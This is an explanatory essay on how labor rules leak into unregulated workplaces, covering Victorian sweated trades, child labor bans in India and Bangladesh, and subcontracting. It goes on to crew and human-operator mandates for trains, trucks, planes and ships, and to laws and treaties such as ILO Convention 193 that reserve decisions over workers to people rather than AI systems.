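Britain's factory laws left most of these routes open. In 1867 Parliament extended the laws to most manufacturing sites with fifty or more workers, but it put smaller workshops under a weaker law that local authorities did little to enforce. Families working in their own rooms faced even fewer limits. A clothing dealer could give cut cloth to a middleman, who paid women to sew it in a back room or at home for as many hours as it took. A House of Lords committee that sat from 1888 to 1890 found very low pay, excessive hours and filthy workplaces in such businesses, which became known as the sweated trades.

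The factory laws were probably only one reason work moved into homes. Dealers who used homeworkers avoided the limits that factory owners had to obey, but they also saved the rent of a factory. A sewing machine fitted in a bedroom, and many mothers could not work away from home. Nobody measured how much work moved because of the laws.

Inspectors could not visit every home, so the Trade Boards Act of 1909 regulated pay instead. Winston Churchill, the minister responsible, told the Commons that in the sweated trades "the good employer is undercut by the bad". The Act first covered tailoring, paper boxes, lace finishing and chain making. In each trade, a board of employers, workers and independent members set a minimum pay rate for work done in factories, workshops and homes.

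At Cradley Heath, near Birmingham, women hammered small chains in sheds behind their houses. Their board set a minimum of 2½ pence an hour, but employers paid by the piece, so they had to pay at least 10 pence for a length of chain that took an ordinary worker four hours to make. An official could check the price against a timed sample without watching anyone work at home. The Act also treated a dealer who gave out work as the employer, so dealers could not avoid the minimum by calling the women self-employed.

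The Act let workers agree in writing to accept less for the first six months, and employers got many chain makers to sign agreements they did not understand. In 1910 about 800 women held out for the new rate and won after ten weeks. The economic historian R. H. Tawney studied chain making and tailoring soon afterward and found that pay had risen without the heavy job losses that opponents had predicted. A minimum rate left employers with less to gain from keeping work out of factories, though it did not stop women from working until midnight.

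### India's ban of 1986

India's Child Labor (Prohibition and Regulation) Act of 1986 barred employers from hiring children under 14 in listed kinds of work, including mining, match making and garment production. It largely exempted farming and let families employ their children in their own businesses. *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2015), a study of the law's effects, cites reports that factories sent materials home with adults so their children could do the work. An employer who broke the law faced a fine of at least 10,000 rupees, prison or both, but a false certificate of age cost 100 rupees.

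A ban like this can increase child work even if no factory's orders move elsewhere. Suppose a family needs 100 rupees a week, of which the parents earn 80 and one child earns 20. After the ban, an employer who still hires the child risks a fine or has to bribe an inspector, so he cuts the child's pay to 18. The family is now 2 rupees short and sends a younger sister to work too. The economist Kaushik Basu had set out this possibility in theory.

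To test it, Bharadwaj and colleagues used national surveys from 1983, 1987–88 and 1993–94, which covered more than 357,000 children aged 6 to 13. They compared children of the same age with and without a sibling aged 10 to 13. Siblings of that age often worked, and the ban was likely to lower their pay. Among 10- to 13-year-olds, the ban raised the share at work by 0.9 percentage points more for children with such a sibling, an increase of about 8% over the rate before the ban. Among those aged 6 to 9, the effect was 0.4 points, or about 25%. Most of the extra work was in the family's business or on its farm.

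Other results fit the same explanation. Children's wages fell by 7.8% relative to adults' wages, and child work rose more in poorer households. The rise was also concentrated in states where inspections were more likely, though the inspection figures come from 1997 to 2005 and may not describe the 1980s well. Affected households owned slightly less and ate slightly less varied food, so the extra work did not make them better off.

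Child work was falling across India between 1983 and 1994, and these estimates suggest that the ban slowed the decline. A simpler comparison, between children under 14 and those aged 14 to 17, gives a larger effect of 2.6 points. But that effect shrinks and loses statistical significance when the comparison is limited to 13- and 14-year-olds, or to the months just before and after the ban. The sibling comparison is more convincing because it does not depend on younger and older children following the same trend.

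The leakage formula can't be applied here because it requires a fall in child employment in the banned occupations, and the study found none. The comparison of siblings shows no change, and the simpler comparison shows a small relative rise. The law was therefore failing inside the factories as well as outside them. Between 2002 and 2008, officials carried out over 3 million inspections and found about 163,000 violations, but won only about 8,700 convictions, or one for every nineteen violations. The risk of conviction apparently lowered children's pay but didn't stop employers from hiring them.

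### Fifty thousand dismissals in Bangladesh

In 1992 Senator Tom Harkin introduced a bill to ban American imports of goods made by children under 15. Bangladesh's clothing factories then employed between 50,000 and 75,000 children under 14, mostly girls, according to UNICEF's *State of the World's Children* (1997). The United States bought about 60% of the industry's output. Harkin reintroduced the bill in 1993, and although Congress had not passed it, factory owners then dismissed an estimated 50,000 children.

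UNICEF, the ILO and local organizations traced some of the children and found them breaking stones, hustling in the streets and working in prostitution, all more dangerous than sewing. Some mothers had left their own factory jobs to look after children who had lost theirs.

Nobody traced enough of the children to calculate a leakage rate, and the figure of 50,000 is also uncertain. ShahidulNews reports that the employers, who had an interest in blaming the bill, used it in an October 1994 press release. But the new work was so much worse that the harm from even moderate leakage could have outweighed the benefit to children who stopped working. If stone-breaking is three times as harmful as sewing, the ban does more harm than good once leakage passes a third.

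In July 1995 the garment manufacturers' association signed an agreement with UNICEF and the ILO that owners would not dismiss any more children until a survey had counted them and schools were ready. The children would then receive a place in school and a monthly payment to replace some of their wages, and the factory would offer each child's job to an adult in the family. The survey covered 1,821 factories and found 10,500 children working there. By October 1996, more than 4,000 had enrolled in 135 new classrooms.

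The program's monitors returned to the factories repeatedly. The share of monitored factories that used child labor fell from 42.5% in 1995 to 4.5% in 2000, according to New Tactics. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Mainstreaming the Verification and Monitoring System for the Elimination of Child Labor* reports that 27,923 children had been withdrawn from work by 2004. The department contributed about $2.1 million, or $75 a child, though the manufacturers, UNICEF and others also paid. The agreement clearly reduced child labor inside the monitored factories, but it came too late to prevent the first dismissals, and these figures do not cover subcontractors outside the association.

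### How many factories are hidden?

Researchers disagree about how much of Bangladesh's clothing industry lies beyond the reach of inspectors. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly (2015), in *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg*, combined official and industry lists and counted more than 7,000 factories producing for export, compared with earlier estimates of 4,000 to 4,500. Their survey teams also walked every street in two districts of Dhaka and found 479 factories. Of these, 32% were informal subcontractors, which had not registered with the government, a trade association or a foreign brand. Nine in ten of the informal factories made at least some goods for export.

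Anner and Bair (2016), in *The Bulk of the Iceberg*, argued that the national count of factories was too high by at least 2,000. It included duplicates, factories that sold only within Bangladesh, and all five factories destroyed at Rana Plaza. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2016), which had published the count, disputed many of these criticisms. But including the Rana Plaza factories is hard to defend, because it suggests that nobody had removed closed businesses from the industry's lists.

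The two sides also measured different things. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly reported that the Accord and the Alliance, the two safety programs run with foreign brands, covered 27% of factories. Anner and Bair calculated that they covered 71% of workers. Both can be roughly right, because the programs covered the largest factories. Informal factories had about 55 workers each, so the 153 that the survey found would employ some 8,400 people, about as many as five typical factories supplying the International Accord's brands. Anner and Bair put informal factories' share of export workers below 2%.

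Subcontracting is much more common than that figure suggests. Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, examined more than 30,000 clothing orders handled by one global supply chain manager and found that suppliers had passed on work without permission in 36% of them. Those orders did not all come from Bangladesh. A brand can also lose track of where work is done on a third of its orders even if few people work in informal factories, because a supplier may pass on only part of an order and the subcontractor may be a registered factory.

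Recent reports have found child labor mainly in these less visible workplaces. RMG Bangladesh's *Study flags child labour in Bangladesh's RMG, industry leaders call it baseless* describes a 2025 study by the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab and the campaign group GoodWeave, which found child labor in export supply chains, especially at subcontractors. Industry leaders called the findings baseless. Every minor the researchers interviewed was working illegally, but the interviews do not show how many others there are. Oxfam Australia also found violations mostly at subcontractors and in home production, according to The Financial Express' *Apparel brands, retailers urged to adopt responsible purchasing practices* (2025).

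### Where child work did fall

Brazil raised its minimum working age from 14 to 16 in 1998. The economists Caio Piza and André Portela Souza compared boys who turned 14 just before and just after the change, and estimated that the ban cut the share of boys in paid work by about 10 percentage points, or 27%. Most of the fall came from boys who had combined a job with school and now only studied. Their families could apparently manage without the wage. But an earlier study by Piza, cited by Bharadwaj and colleagues, found that the ban later helped white workers and harmed nonwhite workers in the job market.

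Compulsory schooling may be easier to enforce than a ban on work, because teachers can see which children are absent. Robert Margo and Aldrich Finegan used the 1900 American census to compare 14-year-olds born a few months apart, only some of whom still had to attend school. In states that also had child labor laws, attendance was clearly higher among those required to attend.

UNICEF credits the decline of child labor in Western countries partly to this combination, along with rising incomes and new technology. It also describes how Hong Kong almost eliminated child labor with more than 250,000 workplace inspections in 1986, photo identity cards for young workers and welfare payments to poor families. The cards dealt with false claims about age, which had undermined inspections in British mills and Indian factories. But Hong Kong was rich and almost entirely urban, so its success does not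 show that inspections would work as well in a poor farming region.

Child labor laws often have little effect. Eric Edmonds and Maheshwor Shrestha studied developing countries and found no jump in employment at the age when work becomes legal, which suggests that younger children were working despite the law.

The latest global estimates put 138 million children in child labor in 2024, 54 million of them in hazardous work, according to UNICEF's *Despite progress, child labour still affects 138 million children globally* (2025). The total was more than 20 million lower than in 2020. According to UNICEF's *Child Labour*, it was 246 million in 2000, and progress would have to be an estimated 11 times faster to end child labor within five years.

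Of these children, 61% work in agriculture, mostly on family and other small farms, and 27% work in services, according to the International Cocoa Initiative's *Summary of the global estimates of child labour, 2024*. The rest, about one in eight, work in industry, which includes factories, mines and building sites. In 1997 UNICEF thought that probably fewer than 5% of child workers were in export industries. Even an import ban with no leakage would therefore miss most working children.

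### When leakage defeats a rule

Leakage does the most damage when work can move cheaply and in large amounts. A dealer in Victorian London could move sewing to another bedroom within a day, but an informal factory with 55 workers cannot easily take over an order for 50,000 shirts. Anner and Bair's figures imply that Bangladesh's informal factories had fewer than 80,000 workers, compared with 2.75 million in factories covered by the Accord and the Alliance. Even if all of those informal workers had been displaced from inspected factories, leakage would have reduced the gain in safety but not come close to canceling it.

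It also matters whether the displaced work competes with the firms that obey the ban. Unregulated workshops that undersell those firms are holdouts, but a child who leaves a clothing factory to break stones takes no orders away from it, so the factory's owner may be satisfied with the ban even if it leaves the child worse off.

Subcontracting loses much of its advantage when the lead firm, the company whose goods the workers make, is held liable. A 1999 California law required clothing companies to guarantee the wages of their contractors' workers, and a 2021 law extended the guarantee to brands that had added extra layers of contractors. A brand therefore gains little from not knowing who made its clothes, but workers still have to show which brand they were working for. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly warn that brands that punish all subcontracting teach suppliers to hide it, and recommend rewarding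 suppliers that disclose it.

The ILO's Convention No. 177, adopted in 1996, requires governments to promote equal treatment between homeworkers and other employees in areas including pay, safety and minimum age. It covers people who make what an employer specifies, even with their own equipment, but not those who are genuinely independent. Little more than a dozen countries have ratified it. In the 1940s, American officials banned most homework in seven trades, including women's clothing and gloves, because they could not enforce the minimum wage in homes. The ban made enforcement easier but took paid work from people who could not leave home.

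Neither liability nor equal pay helps a family that cannot eat without a child's wage. In Ecuador, the government chose poor mothers at random to receive a cash payment worth less than a fifth of what a child could typically earn. Edmonds and Norbert Schady found that, among children already in school, paid work fell by 78% in families that took up the payment. A payment much smaller than the wage can evidently reduce child labor if it comes before the child leaves school. In Bangladesh, the children had already left school, and at 14 they could legally return to the factories. According to New Tactics, keeping them in school after that meant continuing their payments, which raised the program's cost.

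## What happens when the law requires a human operator?

A human-operator mandate is a law that requires a person, or a minimum crew, to be present at a machine that might run with fewer people. Like a limit on working hours, it can serve as a common rule for competing railroads or trucking companies.

The effect of a law requiring a human operator depends on what the operator can do. An operator who is merely present may be unable to change what happens. One who can intervene has the skill, controls and time to stop the machine or take over when it goes wrong. A third kind of operator decides what the machine does.

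| Mandate | Main supporters | What the person must be able to do | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker ahead of a British road engine | Legislators protecting horse traffic | Warn riders and signal the driver to stop | Look at the road |
| Fireman on an American diesel | Firemen's union | Keep watch and help the engineer | Count the crew |
| Second crew member on an American train | Rail unions | Share the crew's safety duties | Count the crew |
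| Safety driver in a driverless truck | Teamsters union | Take over the driving | Look in the cab and check the license |
| Second pilot on an airliner | Pilots' unions and regulators | Fly and land the plane alone | Check licenses and crew lists |
| Minimum crew on a ship | Governments and seafarers' unions | Hold the certificate for each job | Compare the crew with the ship's papers |

### A walker with a red flag

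Britain's *Locomotive Act 1861* required at least two people to drive or conduct a steam engine on the road, and another if it pulled more than two wagons. In 1865 Parliament raised the basic crew to three. One of them had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders, signal the driver to stop when necessary and help with frightened horses.

Grace's Guide's *1865 Locomotive Act* gives the speed limits as 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. At 4 miles an hour, the engine reached any spot about half a minute after the person required to walk ahead of it, which gave a rider some time to calm a horse or turn off the road. Anyone nearby could see whether the walker was there, and the owner could be fined up to £10 for not providing one.

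Parliament dropped the flag requirement for England in 1878 and cut the distance a person had to walk ahead of the vehicle to twenty yards, which gave about ten seconds' warning. Some local authorities still insisted on a flag. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) tells a possibly embellished story about Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz cars, who had his young son carry an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil. The police could hardly deny that the ribbon was red, but no rider would have noticed it from twenty yards away.

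By the 1890s, French and German firms were making light cars, and British enthusiasts and investors wanted to join them. A car that had to follow a person on foot had little advantage over a horse. The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* therefore freed vehicles under three tons from the old restrictions, but it did not repeal the rules for heavy engines. In 1916, Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* still quoted the 1865 penalties as law.

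### Firemen on engines without fires

American rail unions persuaded many states to pass full-crew laws, which fixed the size of train crews. Arkansas's 1907 law required a freight train of 25 or more cars to carry an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen, but exempted short railroads. Brakemen had once climbed along the roofs of moving cars to set the brakes by hand. By 1907, air brakes let the engineer stop the whole train from the cab, and the railroads complained that they were paying men for work that no longer existed. The unions replied that long trains still needed people to inspect them and to warn other trains when the long trains stopped.

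The fireman's job changed even more. On a steam engine, the fireman tended the fire and watched the water in the boiler. A diesel engine has no fire or boiler, but in 1937 the railroads agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most diesels. The union said the fireman served as a second lookout, could help if the engineer collapsed and was training to be an engineer. In the late 1950s, the railroads began a national campaign against what they called featherbedding, or paying for unnecessary workers.

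In August 1963, Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration to prevent a national strike. That November, the arbitrators ruled that the railroads could eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Firemen with at least ten years' service kept their jobs, so many positions disappeared only as people retired or left. In 1972, the railroads and the union agreed to begin phasing out most of the remaining positions.

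The arbitration did not cancel state full-crew laws, and the railroads had to fight them separately. Voters approved measures against these laws in California in 1964 and in Washington in 1966. In Arkansas, a federal trial court found that the laws had no substantial effect on safety and cost the railroads a great deal. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1968 because it thought the evidence on safety was conflicting and legislators should weigh it. Arkansas could therefore keep requiring firemen on some diesels after most of the country had stopped.

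### Is a train with one person less safe?

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor leads the crew, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some railroads have since cut the crew to one.

In July 2013, an oil train with a one-person crew rolled away after the engineer parked it for the night, and derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The explosions and fires killed 47 people. A second person might have set more hand brakes, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size contributed to the accident, according to the dissent in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

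The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the United States, proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, and it tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size* reports that a court rejected that decision in 2021, partly because it amounted to a national rule allowing one-person crews, which the 2016 proposal had not mentioned.

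The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) set a national minimum of two crew members per train, with exceptions. Under the official text in the eCFR, small and mid-sized railroads can keep one-person operations that were already at least two years old. They can also start new ones if the trains carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads need the agency's approval for one-person trains, and must show that one person would be at least as safe as two. Under the exceptions for smaller railroads, a train with a lone engineer must have an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the engineer stops responding.

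The FRA still could not show from accident data that two-person crews were safer than one-person crews. Such data would take a long time to collect. Suppose two-person trains have one serious accident every 10 million miles on average. One-person trains would have about a 37% chance of running 10 million miles without one if they were equally safe, and a 5% chance if they were three times as dangerous, so even a perfect record over that distance would barely rule out a tripling of the risk.

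The agency relied on less direct evidence. Research reports described how engineers and conductors catch each other's mistakes. A former engineer testified that when a child on the track did not respond to the train's horn or bell, the conductor saved the child by running out onto the front of the engine to give a visible warning. Railroads have installed an automatic system that prevents some collisions and derailments, but the FRA identified eight of the conductor's safety functions that the system does not perform.

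The FRA also pointed out that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. That is weak support for the rule. Most of those trains already had two people aboard, so the increase may reflect a safety problem on the railroads but doesn't show that one-person crews caused it.

The agency estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. That estimate left out the wages railroads would have saved by dropping the second person, which the railroads said was the largest cost. The omission matters a great deal if they had intended to switch many trains to one person. Otherwise, the rule costs them little and barely changes how they staff trains.

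On 11 August 2026, the court upheld the rule two to one. The majority held that the FRA did not have to wait for accidents before acting. The dissenting judge thought the agency had reversed its 2019 position on substantially the same evidence. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court discounted the railroads' predicted labor costs partly because the FRA might approve one-person crews.

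The petition process has been slow in at least one case. The Federal Railroad Administration's timetable calls for a decision within 120 days of receiving a petition. First Coast Railroad, a small line in Florida and Georgia, applied in May 2025, but the agency did not publish its notice of the petition until April 2026. The railroad could not begin one-person operations there until it had approval.

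The Trump administration defended the rule it inherited from President Biden. BLET, a union of train engineers, thanked the administration but wants Congress to go further and require a certified engineer and a certified conductor. The union distinguishes between "protecting a number" and protecting the qualified people who do the work. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objects that one-person crews have been operating safely and that no substantial data show a need for two.

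A House committee voted 54 to 11 in May 2026 to add a two-person crew mandate and other rail safety measures to a large transport bill. President Trump backed the measures while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections (Bloomberg Law, *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel*, 2026). The railroads say the measures would cost billions (FreightWaves, *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*). The sponsor, Chris Deluzio, represents a part of Pennsylvania that suffered when a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. That train had three people aboard, so the accident is a better argument for the bill's other measures than for a crew minimum. In September, Congress extended the existing transport law to allow more time to negotiate (Jeans-Gail, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*,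 2026).

### A driver for the driverless truck

The railroads also compete with trucks, which the crew rule does not cover. A study they submitted to the FRA in 2022 warned that automation could give trucking companies an advantage in labor costs. If trucks can run with no one aboard while trains must carry two people, some freight may move from rail to road.

Aurora, an American company, began running trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer. Aurora said this person would only observe and would not operate the vehicle.

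A law requiring a qualified driver would add a wage to the company's expenses and slow its long trips. American rules generally let a trucker drive for 11 hours and then require 10 hours off. A 1,000-mile trip at 60 miles an hour takes about 17 hours without a driver and about 27 with one, because the truck has to stop while the driver rests. The company could avoid the stop by putting two drivers aboard, but it would have to pay both.

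The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have campaigned for such laws to protect jobs and public safety. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a similar bill in 2025. The industry argues that these mandates would delay technology that may save lives. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to get state authorization for driverless trucks but does not require a person on board.

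Cities and states have also argued over driverless taxis. In August 2025, New York City allowed Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, to test up to eight cars with a trained specialist behind the wheel. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing some driverless taxis elsewhere in the state, but she withdrew the plan in February for lack of support. Boston councilors proposed an ordinance in 2025 requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. A taxi company cannot avoid such a rule by moving its Boston trips to another state, but a manufacturer could avoid a similar rule for trucks by moving a warehouse to a state that allows driverless ones.

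The best safety figures come from Waymo itself. Over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its researchers would expect from human drivers on comparable roads. These were taxis in a few cities, so the result is weak evidence about heavy trucks on highways. A legislator considering a mandate would also need a comparison with the same cars carrying a safety driver, but these figures compare them with ordinary drivers.

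A safety driver may fail to step in when the software makes a mistake. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not correctly predict her path. The safety driver was looking down, and federal investigators found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone.

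Uber had used two people in each test car until the previous autumn, when it cut the crew to one. The investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticized Uber for failing to guard against it. People find it hard to keep watching a machine when they almost never have to intervene. An inspector could have confirmed that the driver was in her seat, but not that she would be looking at the road an hour later.

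### Why does a second pilot help?

European and American rules require two pilots on passenger jets, and the second pilot has work to do on every flight. One pilot usually flies while the other handles the radio and checks what the first is doing, and either can land the plane alone.

Some manufacturers and airlines have wanted to let one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights would need smaller crews. In 2017 the bank UBS estimated that pilotless planes could save the industry about $35 billion a year. Pilots' unions say that saving money in these ways would make flying less safe.

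In 2025, the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, published a study of leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that this was as safe as having two. A lone pilot has nobody to catch a mistake and may fall ill or fall asleep. A colleague who has just woken up needs time to understand the situation. EASA decided to work on better cockpit technology instead of preparing rules for smaller crews.

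In February 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. For about ten minutes, the autopilot held the plane steady with no pilot able to control it. The captain then got back into the cockpit, took over and landed safely. The incident shows that automation can cover a short absence, but also that the airline needed someone else who could land the plane.

Under an earlier rule, the second person in the cockpit did not have to be a pilot. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. EASA then recommended that two people remain in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant went in. The attendant could open the door or call for help, but could not take over the flying. In 2016, EASA let airlines drop the practice if they had assessed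 the risk, and German airlines dropped it in 2017.

### Who is awake on the bridge?

Under an international safety convention, the country where a ship is registered decides how many crew it needs and which certificates they must hold, so there is no universal minimum. Ships of 500 gross tons or more carry a document listing these requirements, and inspectors in foreign ports can check the crew against it. But an owner can register the ship in a country that accepts a smaller crew, so governments can compete for registrations by lowering the minimum.

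The full crew may also be too tired to do its work. Britain's marine accident investigators reported in 2004 that a third of the groundings they had studied involved an exhausted officer alone on the bridge at night. A larger crew could share the watches but would cost more in wages. International rules also limit how long sailors may work, but a 2020 study by the World Maritime University found that crews often falsified their records of rest. Inspectors can check the size of a crew much more easily than how long its members sleep, just as factory inspectors could catch night work more easily than overwork by day.

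### Do international mandates last longer?

Elevator operators had no international agreement and little other legal protection. Local codes generally required an attendant only on elevators that needed one to run, so a building owner could install push buttons and dismiss the operator. The economist James Bessen examined 270 occupations in the 1950 American census and found that elevator operator was the only one that had disappeared mainly because of automation.

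An airline would find it much harder to dismiss the second pilot, because even if one government allowed it, the plane would still need permission to fly into other countries. A state that relaxes its truck rules can start attracting business at once, while an airline that flew with one pilot might lose its foreign routes. The need for other countries' permission gives governments a reason to keep to a common rule, though regulators would probably require two pilots on many flights anyway.

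International support has not always preserved jobs that the law required. After the Titanic sank in 1912, governments began negotiating rules that put trained radio operators on large ships. Satellites and automatic distress signals later took over much of their work, and by February 1999 a new international system had replaced the requirement for Morse radio operators. Airliners also lost their flight engineers. American regulators once required one on every airliner above a certain weight, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new jets without one.

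Some local mandates have also lasted a long time. Arkansas's full-crew law was still in force 61 years after it passed, and British towns enforced parts of the Locomotive Acts for decades. The evidence doesn't show that international mandates always last longer, and the cases differ in more than their legal status. The requirement for a second pilot has lasted partly because nobody has shown that a machine can do everything that pilot does, whereas the fireman on a diesel locomotive had already lost his main task.

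None of these mandates guarantees that a person will make the important decisions. A captain may decide whether to divert a flight, but a safety driver usually acts only after the software has chosen what to do. An inspector can check a seat, a license or a crew list in minutes. To learn whether the person could have changed the outcome, the inspector would also need to know what information and how much time the person had, and whether the employer would punish an unnecessary stop.

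## Does the labor precedent carry over to limits on delegating decisions to AI?

On 12 June 2026, the ILO adopted the first labor treaty with binding rules on decisions that software makes about workers. Convention No. 193 covers driving, delivery, data labeling and other work that people get through digital labor platforms, which are apps and websites. It passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The US and New Zealand governments voted against it. The British, Canadian, Indian and Japanese governments abstained, according to Bot Populi.

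Three articles of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) deal with automated systems. Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers, before they start, whether such systems will monitor, evaluate or make decisions about their work, and how far this affects their working conditions. Article 14 requires "responsible use" of the systems, consistent with basic labor rights. Article 15 lets a worker ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms her working arrangements or access to work. She can also ask for a review if the system withholds her pay, suspends or closes her account, or ends her engagement. The platform must have "appropriate human involvement" in carrying out these duties.

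If a delivery app's software closes a rider's account for suspected fraud, the rider can ask for the reason and for a review, but nobody has to look at the case before the account closes. The software can also keep choosing who gets each order. Workers can therefore appeal some automated decisions, but the platform can still automate as many as it likes.

The convention doesn't define "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano (2026), in *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*, reads it as requiring a person who can examine the facts and reverse the outcome. This reading is sensible because software that checks its own work with the same data will usually reach the same answer. But the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled Article 15 in private, so there is little record of what they meant. A platform could claim to comply by having a clerk click "confirm", and the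 ILO has already spent decades arguing over what a vague word in Convention No. 87 covers.

The convention takes effect twelve months after two states ratify it. No state appears to have done so yet, so the earliest it could take effect would be December 2027. In September, unions in Mauritius were still lobbying the labor minister to ratify, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. In Argentina, whose government abstained, two members of Congress have proposed a law to approve the convention (Paulón and Farías, in *Ley aprobatoria del Convenio N°193 sobre el trabajo decente*). MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, expect dozens of countries to ratify, but not the United States.

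An American platform would still have to obey the convention's rules in any country that ratified and applied them, because they cover everyone who works there. But data labeling can easily move to a country without the rules, even though a taxi ride in Mauritius can't. The convention also doesn't cover ordinary companies, where most automated management happens. In a 2025 OECD survey cited in Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*, 90% of American managers worked in firms that used at least one automated management tool.

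### Laws and contracts that reserve a decision

Some rules go further and keep a decision for a person from the start. Under the European Union's 2024 directive on platform work, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change treatment on the ground that a patient doesn't need it. Health insurers there can still let software approve treatment, so the rule slows only the decisions most likely to harm patients.

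Europe's general data protection law is broader but easier to avoid. Its Article 22 restricts decisions with serious effects that rest "solely" on automated processing, so a company may try to escape it by adding a person at the end of the process. In 2023 the EU's highest court made this harder when it ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

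Unions have also won limits. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and got a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI or from giving AI a writing credit. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their next contract, which runs to 2030, kept a ban on port equipment that works with no human involvement. West Coast ports have a separate contract that allows automated terminals, so shippers can send some cargo there if the eastern ports become too expensive.

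### A signature in 1.2 seconds

A person who signs a decision may have had little to do with making it. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software to flag claims for rejection, and that over two months its doctors rejected more than 300,000 of these claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the process sped up payment for routine tests and denied nobody care because it took place after treatment.

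At five minutes a claim, the same batch would have taken 25,000 hours. An inspector could find a gap that large by comparing the number of decisions with the hours on the payroll, without judging any of the cases. Requiring a minimum amount of staff time per decision would therefore make violations easier to detect, much as the 1850 Factory Act did by fixing one working day for everyone. Staff could still spend the required time without using their judgment, just as a safety driver can sit in the seat without watching the road. An inspector could test whether reviewers are exercising judgment by adding obviously wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many they catch.

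Reviews can change outcomes when someone asks for them. KFF, an American health research organization, found that patients in private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of refusals to authorize care in 2023 and won about 82% of those appeals, so reviewers overturned roughly one refusal in ten. Many of the original refusals did not come from software, and some appeals succeeded because a doctor sent missing papers. Still, the figures suggest that a right to review on request, like the one in Convention No. 193, helps the few people who use it but leaves most decisions unchanged.

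Putting a person in charge can also make decisions worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. As AI improves, a law that keeps people deciding will therefore become harder to defend on grounds of accuracy, and its supporters would have to argue that human control is worth some mistakes.

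### Certifying countries

National rules don't solve the problem of competition from rivals abroad. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting common standards. Members would refuse goods whose production involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The proposal borrows from aviation, where the United States can ban a country's airlines if its government fails to meet international safety standards.

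Most trade penalties require some government to give up trade by imposing them, which is why governments did so little after the ILO's resolution on Myanmar. Trager and colleagues suggest making the import and export bans a condition of certification, so a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. They acknowledge that the arrangement could break down if a large market left, since the remaining members would then give up much more trade.

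Customs officers can't tell from a shirt or an insurance policy whether AI made the decisions behind it. Certification would let them check where the AI came from instead, much as they check where cotton came from under the Uyghur Act. But cotton has to pass through a port, while a company can use AI on a foreign server without importing anything. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than goods. Import bans would also have to satisfy the trade rules on refusing goods because of how they were made.

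The standards that Trager and colleagues sketch mainly concern the development and safe release of powerful models. They include licenses for large training projects, for the firms that run them and for data centers above a certain size. Under these standards, an insurer could still let a licensed model from a certified country decide every claim. To limit competitive delegation, the organization would need a further standard on which decisions people must make, and its members would need a way to detect reviewers who approve everything.

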